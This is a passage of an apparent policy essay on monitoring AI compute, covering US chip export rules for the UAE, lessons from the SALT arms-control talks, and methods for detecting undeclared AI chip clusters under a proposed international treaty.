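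The July rule has an address column intended to help exporters identify approved buyers. For G42 and Core42, the column contains only the word "reserved", and a note allows approved buyers to receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE. HUMAIN has set aside 50 megawatts for an American client that it doesn't name. At HUMAIN's ratio of power to chips, that is enough for about 15,000 Vera Rubin chips.

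The detailed licence conditions are also not public, because American law normally keeps licensing information confidential. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders don't know how the chip approvals relate to the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States or to American security commitments.

There are defensible reasons for keeping some of this secret. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). After that, a host government could reasonably share a building plan with Washington but not want to publish it. The risk of attack doesn't justify hiding the total number of chips, which would be of little use in choosing a target.

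### Checks on who rents the chips

A chip can stay in Abu Dhabi while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The November rule addresses this by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to G42, because the July exemption doesn't override controls based on how a buyer uses the chips.

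The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits used in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8) or its 16-bit speed (989 × 16). This avoids the problem with numerical precision that makes Chinese announcements hard to interpret.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

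The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. A cluster of that size is small, but it could do the main training of DeepSeek's V3 in under five months if its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work across sites, since the rule adds together sites that share computing over a network.

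Suppliers have to do much of the checking. They must ask a foreign data centre how it vets its customers and whether any belong to companies in the restricted countries, and they must keep a record of what they learn. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The data centre itself needs permission if it later starts renting installed chips above the limit to customers that belong to companies in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

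Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies receiving chips in five countries with a higher risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore, are exempt from the licence requirement but must report monthly. The public cannot see these reports.

A court might decide that BIS has exceeded its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Both suggest that BIS doubted whether existing law gave it that authority.

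### Location checks on exported chips

Congress has considered requiring chips to help show where they are. One way is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Abu Dhabi gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can't speed up the answer, and delaying it only makes the chip seem farther away. The method works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

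Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, still describes a location requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill no longer forced companies to install tracking or a remote off-switch, and that their existing security practices could count toward compliance.

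The looser version seems to have survived. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than regular stock counts, which would be much easier for a dishonest owner to fake than location tracking.

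In early December this was still a bill. It has a good chance of passing because the last committee chairman has agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Before he agreed, the head of one advocacy group told Marketplace that at least a couple of the pending chip measures had up to a 65% chance of passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

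Nvidia moved first, announcing on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for American government audits. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but that objection is now much less credible.

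### Whether Washington would enforce its conditions

Critics doubt that Washington would cut off a partner it needs for other reasons. The July rule mentions the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States. Four days before Donald Trump returned to office, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had started. The rule also promises favourable treatment for licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed UAE investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

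Supporters can reply that the exemption expires after nine months, which gives Washington a regular chance to withdraw it. But renewal doesn't depend on accurate reporting. G42 can keep its status by becoming an American company, and the rule doesn't mention G42's assurance framework. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, though they haven't shown that G42 has diverted any chips.

### What the hosts give up

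The hosts' main objection is that American oversight undermines what they sell. G42 offers "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computing power while keeping legal control of their data. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company even if the data is stored abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch.

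This is a strong objection to American ownership but a weaker one to reporting. A government can learn that a hall holds 6,000 Blackwell chips without reading anything stored on them. Customer checks are more intrusive, because a ministry in another country may not want Washington to know that it rents from G42. A host country could collect some of the information itself and decide what to pass on. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

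### Why this depends on the supplier

Washington can set these conditions only while Gulf companies have nowhere else to buy enough good chips. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it still struggles to make enough for China. Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the Biden administration's stricter export rules would push allies towards Chinese suppliers. That threat isn't very credible while Huawei's chips are scarce, but it would become more credible if Huawei had a surplus to export.

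The host countries also have some influence over the United States. The UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Brookings warns that a country hosting a large share of American AI infrastructure could use it as leverage in a dispute. As the campuses grow, Washington may find it harder to punish a host for poor reporting.

China is already in a stronger position. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of the H200 to Chinese buyers case by case. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, included adequate security at the recipient and independent testing of the chips in the United States. The testing could confirm a chip's performance before export but not its location afterwards. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling H200s to China. Chinese developers can still use Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, so threatening to withhold the H200 wouldn't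 persuade Beijing to declare its clusters.

Reporting also fails when a company buys through intermediaries. In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, American prosecutors and journalists had to reconstruct where the hardware went because the normal sales records didn't show it. Even accurate reports from G42 would cover only the chips it admits to having. If the UAE also bought Chinese chips, or used a shell company to buy American ones, Washington's records would understate the country's total.

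## How the SALT agreements limited missiles without full Soviet disclosure

The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so the United States couldn't make it report how many it had by threatening to cut off supplies. The two countries still began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and agreed on their first missile limits in 1972, seven years before the Soviet Union signed an official count of its forces.

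### The 1972 freeze

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each side promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of these launchers were silos, reinforced shafts in the ground. The agreement was to last five years and allowed both sides to replace old missiles with better ones.

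The text gives no total for ICBM launchers. The Arms Control Association puts the limits at 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The negotiators didn't need to write these numbers down because analysts could check a freeze just by comparing new satellite images with old ones and looking for new silos.

Submarines needed explicit numbers because the agreement let both sides add modern ones if they retired older weapons:

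| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Most submarine missile launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Launchers above which each new one had to replace an old one | 656 | 740 |

Under the SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union would check each other's compliance with "national technical means", satellites and other intelligence methods that a state uses without the other's consent. Both promised not to interfere with these methods or use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways to verify an agreement without entering the other country.

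The ban on concealment exempted current building and overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could presumably keep it. The American delegation was concerned enough to issue its own statement stressing that the ban mattered for places where submarines were berthed or being completed.

### Whose numbers the negotiators used

The day before the signing, the two sides were still arguing about how many submarines the Soviet Union had. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the Soviets had 41 to 43 modern submarines. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, claimed 48, and Kissinger told him the Americans didn't believe it.

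Both sides already accepted the ceiling of 62 submarines and 950 launchers. Kissinger said the Americans had come up with the 62 by adding their estimate of the modern fleet to the older weapons that the Soviet Union might replace. The two sides disagreed about the starting number of launchers. Smirnov multiplied 48 submarines by 16 launchers each to get 768, while the Americans proposed 740. To build up to 950 launchers, the Soviet Union would have to retire 210 old ones if the count started at 740 but only 182 if it started at 768, so it had a reason to exaggerate its fleet.

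Kissinger offered to leave the current number of submarines out of the agreement. The Soviets could claim 48, provided that they retired old missiles when they built the next one. They eventually accepted a figure of 740 missiles and agreed that it included those on older nuclear-powered submarines, which carried three each. That left about 70 missiles on old diesel submarines, which would count only if the Soviet Union replaced them with modern ones. Kissinger told the Soviets they didn't have to confirm the figure of 70.

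The two sides negotiated the figure of 740 launchers rather than basing it on a count. Kissinger's figures imply that about 30 of these were on older nuclear submarines, leaving 710 for the modern ones. That is enough for about 44 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, a number between Kissinger's estimate and Smirnov's claim.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the talks, described the same pattern at a 1994 conference. In the transcript, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994), he recalls that the Soviets always waited for the Americans to offer figures. They sometimes added or subtracted, he said, "but all the numbers were American". He was exaggerating, since Smirnov had offered 48, but the main numbers of 1972 did come from the Americans.

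Soviet diplomats often had no figures to offer because their military withheld them. In an extract published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin says he used the Western name "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber in his telegrams because he didn't know what his own country called it. He once asked why diplomats couldn't visit a factory or an airfield, but the sites were top secret.

The Soviet military knew how many missiles it had, but the Chinese government may not know how many smuggled AI chips private companies hold. Even if it wanted to be open in negotiations over chips, it might first have to find out how many there are before it could make an accurate declaration.

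### The Soviet count of 1979

SALT II, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, limited totals. According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers at first, and 2,250 from January 1981. To know how many weapons each side had to remove, the negotiators needed an agreed starting count. They signed a joint data base for 1 November 1978, and each government then declared its numbers on the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces both:

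| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 weapons to meet the first limit and another 150 to meet the second. Dobrynin overlooked the official count behind these figures in his recollection. In 1972 the Soviets could dispute an American estimate without committing to a full count. After 1979, if American analysts found more than 1,398 ICBM launchers, they could point to a document the chief Soviet negotiator had signed.

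The United States probably learned little about the number of launchers from the declaration. If the Soviet Union had 1,618 silos in 1972 and retired 210 to make room for new submarine launchers, it would have had 1,408 left, within 1% of the number it declared. This match isn't an independent test, because some of the retired launchers may have been on submarines, and Soviet officials may have adjusted their count to match the American one.

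Neither country ratified SALT II. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments later said they would keep to the limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both honoured them until 1986, but Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985.

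The Soviet Union disclosed much more under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 than under SALT. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged data on their missiles and where they kept them, and let inspectors check the data and watch the missiles being destroyed. Many of these missiles were mobile, so satellite images alone would have been much less reliable than they were for silos. AI chips are also easy to move, so in this respect the INF Treaty is a closer precedent for them than SALT.

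### How chips differ from silos

SALT worked without inspectors largely because silos are big, stay in one place and have no civilian use, and because each country had few enough of them to count. AI chips share none of these features, but the largest data centres share some:

| | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1979 | AI chips | Largest data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Big enough to hold an ICBM | 72 fit in a rack two metres tall | Whole campuses |
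| Can the owner move them? | No | Yes | No, but the chips inside can be moved |
| Number | 1,398 | 907,000 of Huawei's 910Cs alone | 96 in Epoch AI's worldwide database |
| Civilian use | None | Yes | Yes |

Movable weapons were already a problem in 1972. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based ICBM launchers but withdrew the proposal to get an agreement. It could only declare that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

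Epoch AI estimates that 96 large data centres hold nearly half of the world's AI compute, so an agreement could cover much of that capacity by monitoring far fewer sites than the Soviet Union had missile silos.

The civilian use of chips is a political problem as much as a technical one. A freeze on silos did not restrict civilian businesses, but a freeze on data centres would also limit hospitals, banks and online shops. Governments would want exemptions, and satellite images can't show whether a data centre qualifies for one.

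Outsiders also know far less about Chinese chips than the Americans knew about Soviet missiles. Smirnov's claim of 48 submarines was 12–17% above Kissinger's estimate. The high end of ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China is almost three times the low end.

### Choosing a limit that satellites can check

The SALT negotiators counted launchers because American and Soviet satellites could photograph them. A similar AI agreement could ban new data centres above a certain power capacity, or limit the cooling equipment at existing ones. Under such a ban, China would have to stop building large data centres but wouldn't have to disclose how many chips it had when the ban began.

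Such a freeze would still allow owners to replace their chips with better ones. Huawei could more than double the computing power of the buildings already operating at Horinger by switching to Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, with no visible construction. SALT I had the same weakness because it limited launchers but not warheads, so a silo whose missile carried several warheads counted the same as a silo with a single warhead. By 1979 the Soviet Union had 608 launchers for ICBMs with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

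SALT II included a rule that could help when outsiders are unsure what is inside a building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, if a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for firing ICBMs, every launcher of that type counted towards the limit, except those used for tests and training. The country couldn't avoid the limit by saying that a silo was empty.

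An AI agreement could similarly count every hall with dense cooling as if it were full of the best chips available. Under that rule, the four finished AI buildings at Horinger would count as about 350,000 H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of what is running there. Huawei would then have a strong reason to disclose which chips it has there to get a lower count. But Beijing would probably reject the rule unless it came with a trusted way to correct the count. The Soviet Union could accept a similar rule more easily because most of its silos did hold missiles.

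Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to define their terms carefully. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to "significantly" enlarge their silos, and the American delegation, with Soviet agreement, defined this to mean that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10–15%. If a silo became 15% wider and 15% deeper, its volume would grow by 52%, enough to hold a much bigger missile. An AI limit in petaflops could be even looser if it didn't specify the numerical precision.

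Satellite images also can't always show what a building is for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses an allegation that the Soviet Union broke the freeze by building new "special-purpose silos", which were launch control facilities. The two sides had set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss such questions. An AI agreement would need a similar body, since a new hall with dense cooling could be used for AI or weather forecasting.

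SALT's ban on concealment would be useful in an agreement on compute but would need rewriting. Chips always sit indoors, and SALT's exception for existing practices would let owners keep them there. The new ban would have to cover acts such as hiding cooling towers or disguising a building's heat. SALT's wording probably wouldn't cover officials who remove tenders and filings from public websites, so negotiators would have to decide whether the new ban should.

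### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that checking AI treaties would plausibly pose many of the same problems as checking nuclear ones. In both cases, inspectors have to protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced adversaries and track dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) across a whole country. Nuclear inspectors' experience with dual-use items is a good answer to the objection that chips are too widely used to monitor, but it comes from agreements other than SALT. Under those agreements, inspectors check civilian stocks of uranium and plutonium.

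Baker thinks states are less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI because they give AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the risks become more pressing. In the SALT talks, willingness mattered even when the technology worked. Dobrynin recalled that American negotiators asked for so many concessions in the name of verification and ratification that Moscow became suspicious of their motives. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, replied that the Senate did need to know whether the Soviets could cheat. Beijing could easily suspect, perhaps correctly, that a request for chip counts was meant to help Washington enforce its export controls.

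*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the more basic objection that experts can verify nuclear agreements by comparing physical measurements with objective standards, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. This is a serious problem for an agreement that bans dangerous behaviour or capabilities, but much less of one for a limit on compute, because chips, electricity and heat are physical and inspectors can measure them.

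Small violations could matter more under a compute limit than they did under SALT. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 extra launchers in 1979, its declared total would have been only 2% too low, and the nuclear balance would hardly have changed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, less than 0.1% of the AI compute that China officially reports. A hidden cluster of that size would hardly matter under a limit on China's total compute, but it could be used to break a limit on individual training runs.

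## Finding clusters that a state has not declared

In 1979 American analysts could compare the Soviet Union's declared launchers with their own count from satellite images. An agreement on AI chips would also need an outside count, and nobody has a precise one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that shows how much would depend on that count. The institute wants to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until someone can do it safely.

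The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The agreement would have prohibited training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Secret training would defeat these limits, so each state must also declare every cluster of more than 16 H100e. Two eight-chip H100 servers are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building exceeds it. The Blackwell rack in the Shanghai loan documents, at about 180 H100e, would have to be declared even on its own. States have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and under private ownership, but inspectors monitor them. Owners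 of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

### Checking whether a declaration is complete

Inspectors can visit every site on a register and count the chips there. They will then know whether the register is right about those sites, but not whether it leaves any out. To find that out, they need an estimate of the country's total that doesn't come from the declaration:

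undeclared chips = estimated total − declared chips

ChinaTalk's supply-side count put China's total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would be under 4% of the central figure, and the range is thirty times as wide. If China declared 2.7 million and left that cluster out, the declared total would still fall within the range. So would a declaration of 2 million that left out 800,000.

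Chinese companies rent about a million of the 2.8 million chips abroad, and the host countries would have to declare those. The central estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million, with a range of roughly 1.1 to 3.0 million. Outsiders would have to know that total to within about 5% to notice 100,000 missing, but the true figure could be two-thirds higher than the central estimate.

A bad estimate can also make an honest state look guilty. If China had 1.3 million H100e and declared them all, an American official who trusted the central estimate would think it was hiding another half a million. Smuggled chips that Beijing doesn't know about could also create a gap between the estimate and an honest declaration.

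China would have the same trouble with the United States, which has more compute. If American cloud companies hold about 16 million H100e, as King's figures suggest, a 1% error would be 160,000 H100e.

The register would help narrow the uncertainty. Inspectors could take Nvidia's sales records and cross off every serial number that appears on any country's register. The remaining numbers would belong to chips that nobody had declared, including smuggled ones, though they wouldn't show where those chips were. This would be a much better check than subtracting one rough total from another.

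Checking the register against sales records works less well for chips that China makes itself, which account for about half of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count for the country. Huawei and other Chinese firms hold those sales records, so the Chinese government could change both the records and the register if it wanted to hide a cluster. Outsiders could still use independent records from TSMC and the foreign memory makers to set a ceiling on how many chips Huawei had made with their parts. That ceiling will become less useful as China makes more of these parts at home.

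### How soon an undeclared cluster could break the limit

If 100,000 H100s trained a model at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run would pass the banned level in:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) = 25,300 seconds, or about 7 hours

A cluster of 10,000 H100e, a third of one percent of ChinaTalk's total, would take ten times as long, or just under three days.

| Undeclared cluster (H100e) | Share of 2.8 million | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
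|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.6% | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.36% | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 0.036% | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.004% | 2.9 days | 10 months |
| 16 | 0.0006% | 18 days | 5 years |

The last row shows why the allowance is 16 H100s. Someone with that many chips could do a small training run without telling anybody, but would need years to reach the banned level.

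Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which makes training runs 2.5 times faster than in the table. On those assumptions, 1,000 H100e would take 11.7 days to exceed the limit and 100 would take 117 days. The timetable for finding clusters follows these figures closely. Under it, governments should be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most owners would therefore come under monitoring just before they could finish a banned run. The timetable fails for the very largest clusters, which could finish one within hours, and it does not address clusters that a state deliberately leaves undeclared.

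The owner of a secret cluster would also have no reason to stop at the legal maximum of 10^24 FLOP. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100e could do 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A cluster ten times larger could do 340 times the legal maximum in the same time.

### What satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an agreement on compute into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. It concludes that as the cluster needed for a violation gets smaller, finding undeclared chips would become impractical for governments before the other two problems do. Yet two of the eight proposals it compares contain no measures for finding them.

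Sales records and company documents can identify who owns many AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. (These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million of those units.) However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. The tracing also helps least in China, where it would matter most, because Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million chips to the country without tracing them to a company.

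Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate to 10,000 H100e, unless someone has tried to hide them. The cooling equipment makes the building recognisable, as it did at Horinger. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling of a much bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention.

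Smaller clusters lose this distinguishing feature:

| Cluster (H100e) | Power (MW) | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

The number of places to check also grows as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small clusters. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but one of 0.1 megawatts could come from a cold store or a telephone exchange.

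Even a large data centre may not contain AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Infrared images could help, since a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. Satellites are therefore best for listing suspicious sites, which inspectors would then have to visit.

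At Horinger's ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold less than 5,000 H100e of computing power, compared with about 12,000 if it used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A secret cluster of Chinese chips would therefore need more power than an equally capable one built from smuggled American chips, and so be easier to spot. This difference will shrink as Huawei's chips become more efficient.

### How good the 10-megawatt figure is

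The only direct test behind the 10-megawatt figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest belonged to a university.

Four misses are weak evidence that the program cannot recognise small data centres, since a program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The argument from cooling equipment is a better reason than the test to expect failures below 10 megawatts.

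False alarms matter as well as misses. In a country with a million large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would send inspectors to 10,000 sites with no undeclared cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues, who ran no test, reach a similar view. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. That leaves a big gap between the clusters satellites can find and those states would have to declare under the draft, since 10,000 chips is over 600 times its threshold of 16 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s falls in this gap. Running at the speed achieved with V3, the cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days.

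### Sites that a state deliberately hides

These limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If a state were actively hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They add that hiding 100,000 would be difficult, and that nobody has studied the question well. They base their upper bound on sales, expecting about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after more tracing. The bound is correct but too loose to be reassuring, because a cluster a tenth that size could break the draft's limit in an afternoon.

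The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the remaining 1.5% is a share of the chips in China or in the world. If it is a share of those in China, about 27,000 H100e would stay hidden. But according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, the plan's supporting documents give an estimate that uses the world total. They estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. That would be 20,000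 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or up to about a sixth of the AI compute in China. The post says that members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

None of this is evidence that China or any other state has such a site. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but they expect governments to become more interested in them as AI becomes more important to national power. An agreement could give a state a reason to build one, because a secret cluster is worth more when everyone else has stopped training.

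### Tracking new chips from the factory

One reply is that old chips matter less each year. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, none can join the hidden stock, and the chips already in it will gradually fail. The draft would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing, assembly and installation. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

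The supply chain makes this practical, at least outside China. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the lithography machines they require, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

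But China already has chip factories that it doesn't need to hide. Tracking would work there only if Beijing let foreign inspectors into the plants that make Huawei's chips, and if the inspectors counted nearly all of the output. If a tenth of the 910C production that ChinaTalk forecasts for 2026 (230,000 to 460,000 H100e) went uncounted each year, the missing chips would be enough for a 100,000-H100e cluster in roughly two to four years. Inspectors could make it harder to hide chips by also counting the memory that goes into each one.

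Starting to track chips early would also help, because chips that leave the factory during negotiations would otherwise already be in circulation when tracking began. The Plan A estimate gives China a year's head start for this reason. The United States and China could begin exchanging production figures before they agree on any limit.

Ageing also reduces the danger from hidden chips less than it seems to. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which falls only when those chips break, not when the rest of the world's stock grows. If a state hid 100,000 H100e and 10% of the surviving chips failed each year, it would still have about 59,000 after five years.

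Each surviving chip could also achieve more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the reduction over five years would be a factor of 243, so the 59,000 surviving H100e could train a model that would have taken 14 million at the start. Two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to cancel out this progress. Tracking new chips is still necessary, because the hidden stock could otherwise grow without limit, but it can't make up for a bad count at the start unless algorithms also stop improving.

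### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Builders, cooling technicians, chip sellers and AI researchers would all know something about a secret cluster, so they can reveal what satellites miss. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers, but not satellites or power records, as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 H100e. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that the makers of other data-centre equipment could supply evidence, because data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips.

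How much this helps depends on how likely each person who knows about a cluster is to reveal it, which nobody knows. For example, if 50 people know about a secret cluster and each has a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 78%. If each person's chance is only 0.1% per year, it drops to 14%. The 1% rate might suit a commercial project in a country that legally protects whistleblowers. The 0.1% rate seems more realistic for a military project whose staff the government has chosen for their discretion, and whose families it could punish. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so this method, like satellite imagery, works less well on them.

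Scher and colleagues argue that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were frightened of AI, and that frightened people are more likely to report a secret project. This is reasonable, but a project's frightened staff could also decide that their country needs a secret cluster in case the other side has one.

Tips and satellite images are most valuable when inspectors can act on them. The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites that aren't on the register. Under its governance article, an executive council must approve these inspections. The council's first members are the United States and China, and it makes proactive decisions by consensus. Read literally, these rules would let either country block a visit to its own secret site. Negotiators would have to close this gap, because otherwise a good tip might lead only to an argument. Even a refusal would give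 the other side some information, though, and a state that kept refusing would find it hard to persuade anyone that its declaration was complete.

Intelligence is therefore probably the best way to find a medium-sized hidden cluster, but it can't prove that none exists. It also favours countries with large spy agencies. Smaller members of the agreement would have to trust what the United States and China chose to tell them.

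### Setting a higher limit

Governments could instead choose a limit that only a large cluster could break. The draft's 10^24 FLOP is strict compared with other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list one with a ban above 10^25 FLOP and two with bans above 10^27. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the difference is large:

| Training banned above | Time for 1,000 H100e | Time for 10,000 H100e | Time for 100,000 H100e |
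|---|---|---|---|
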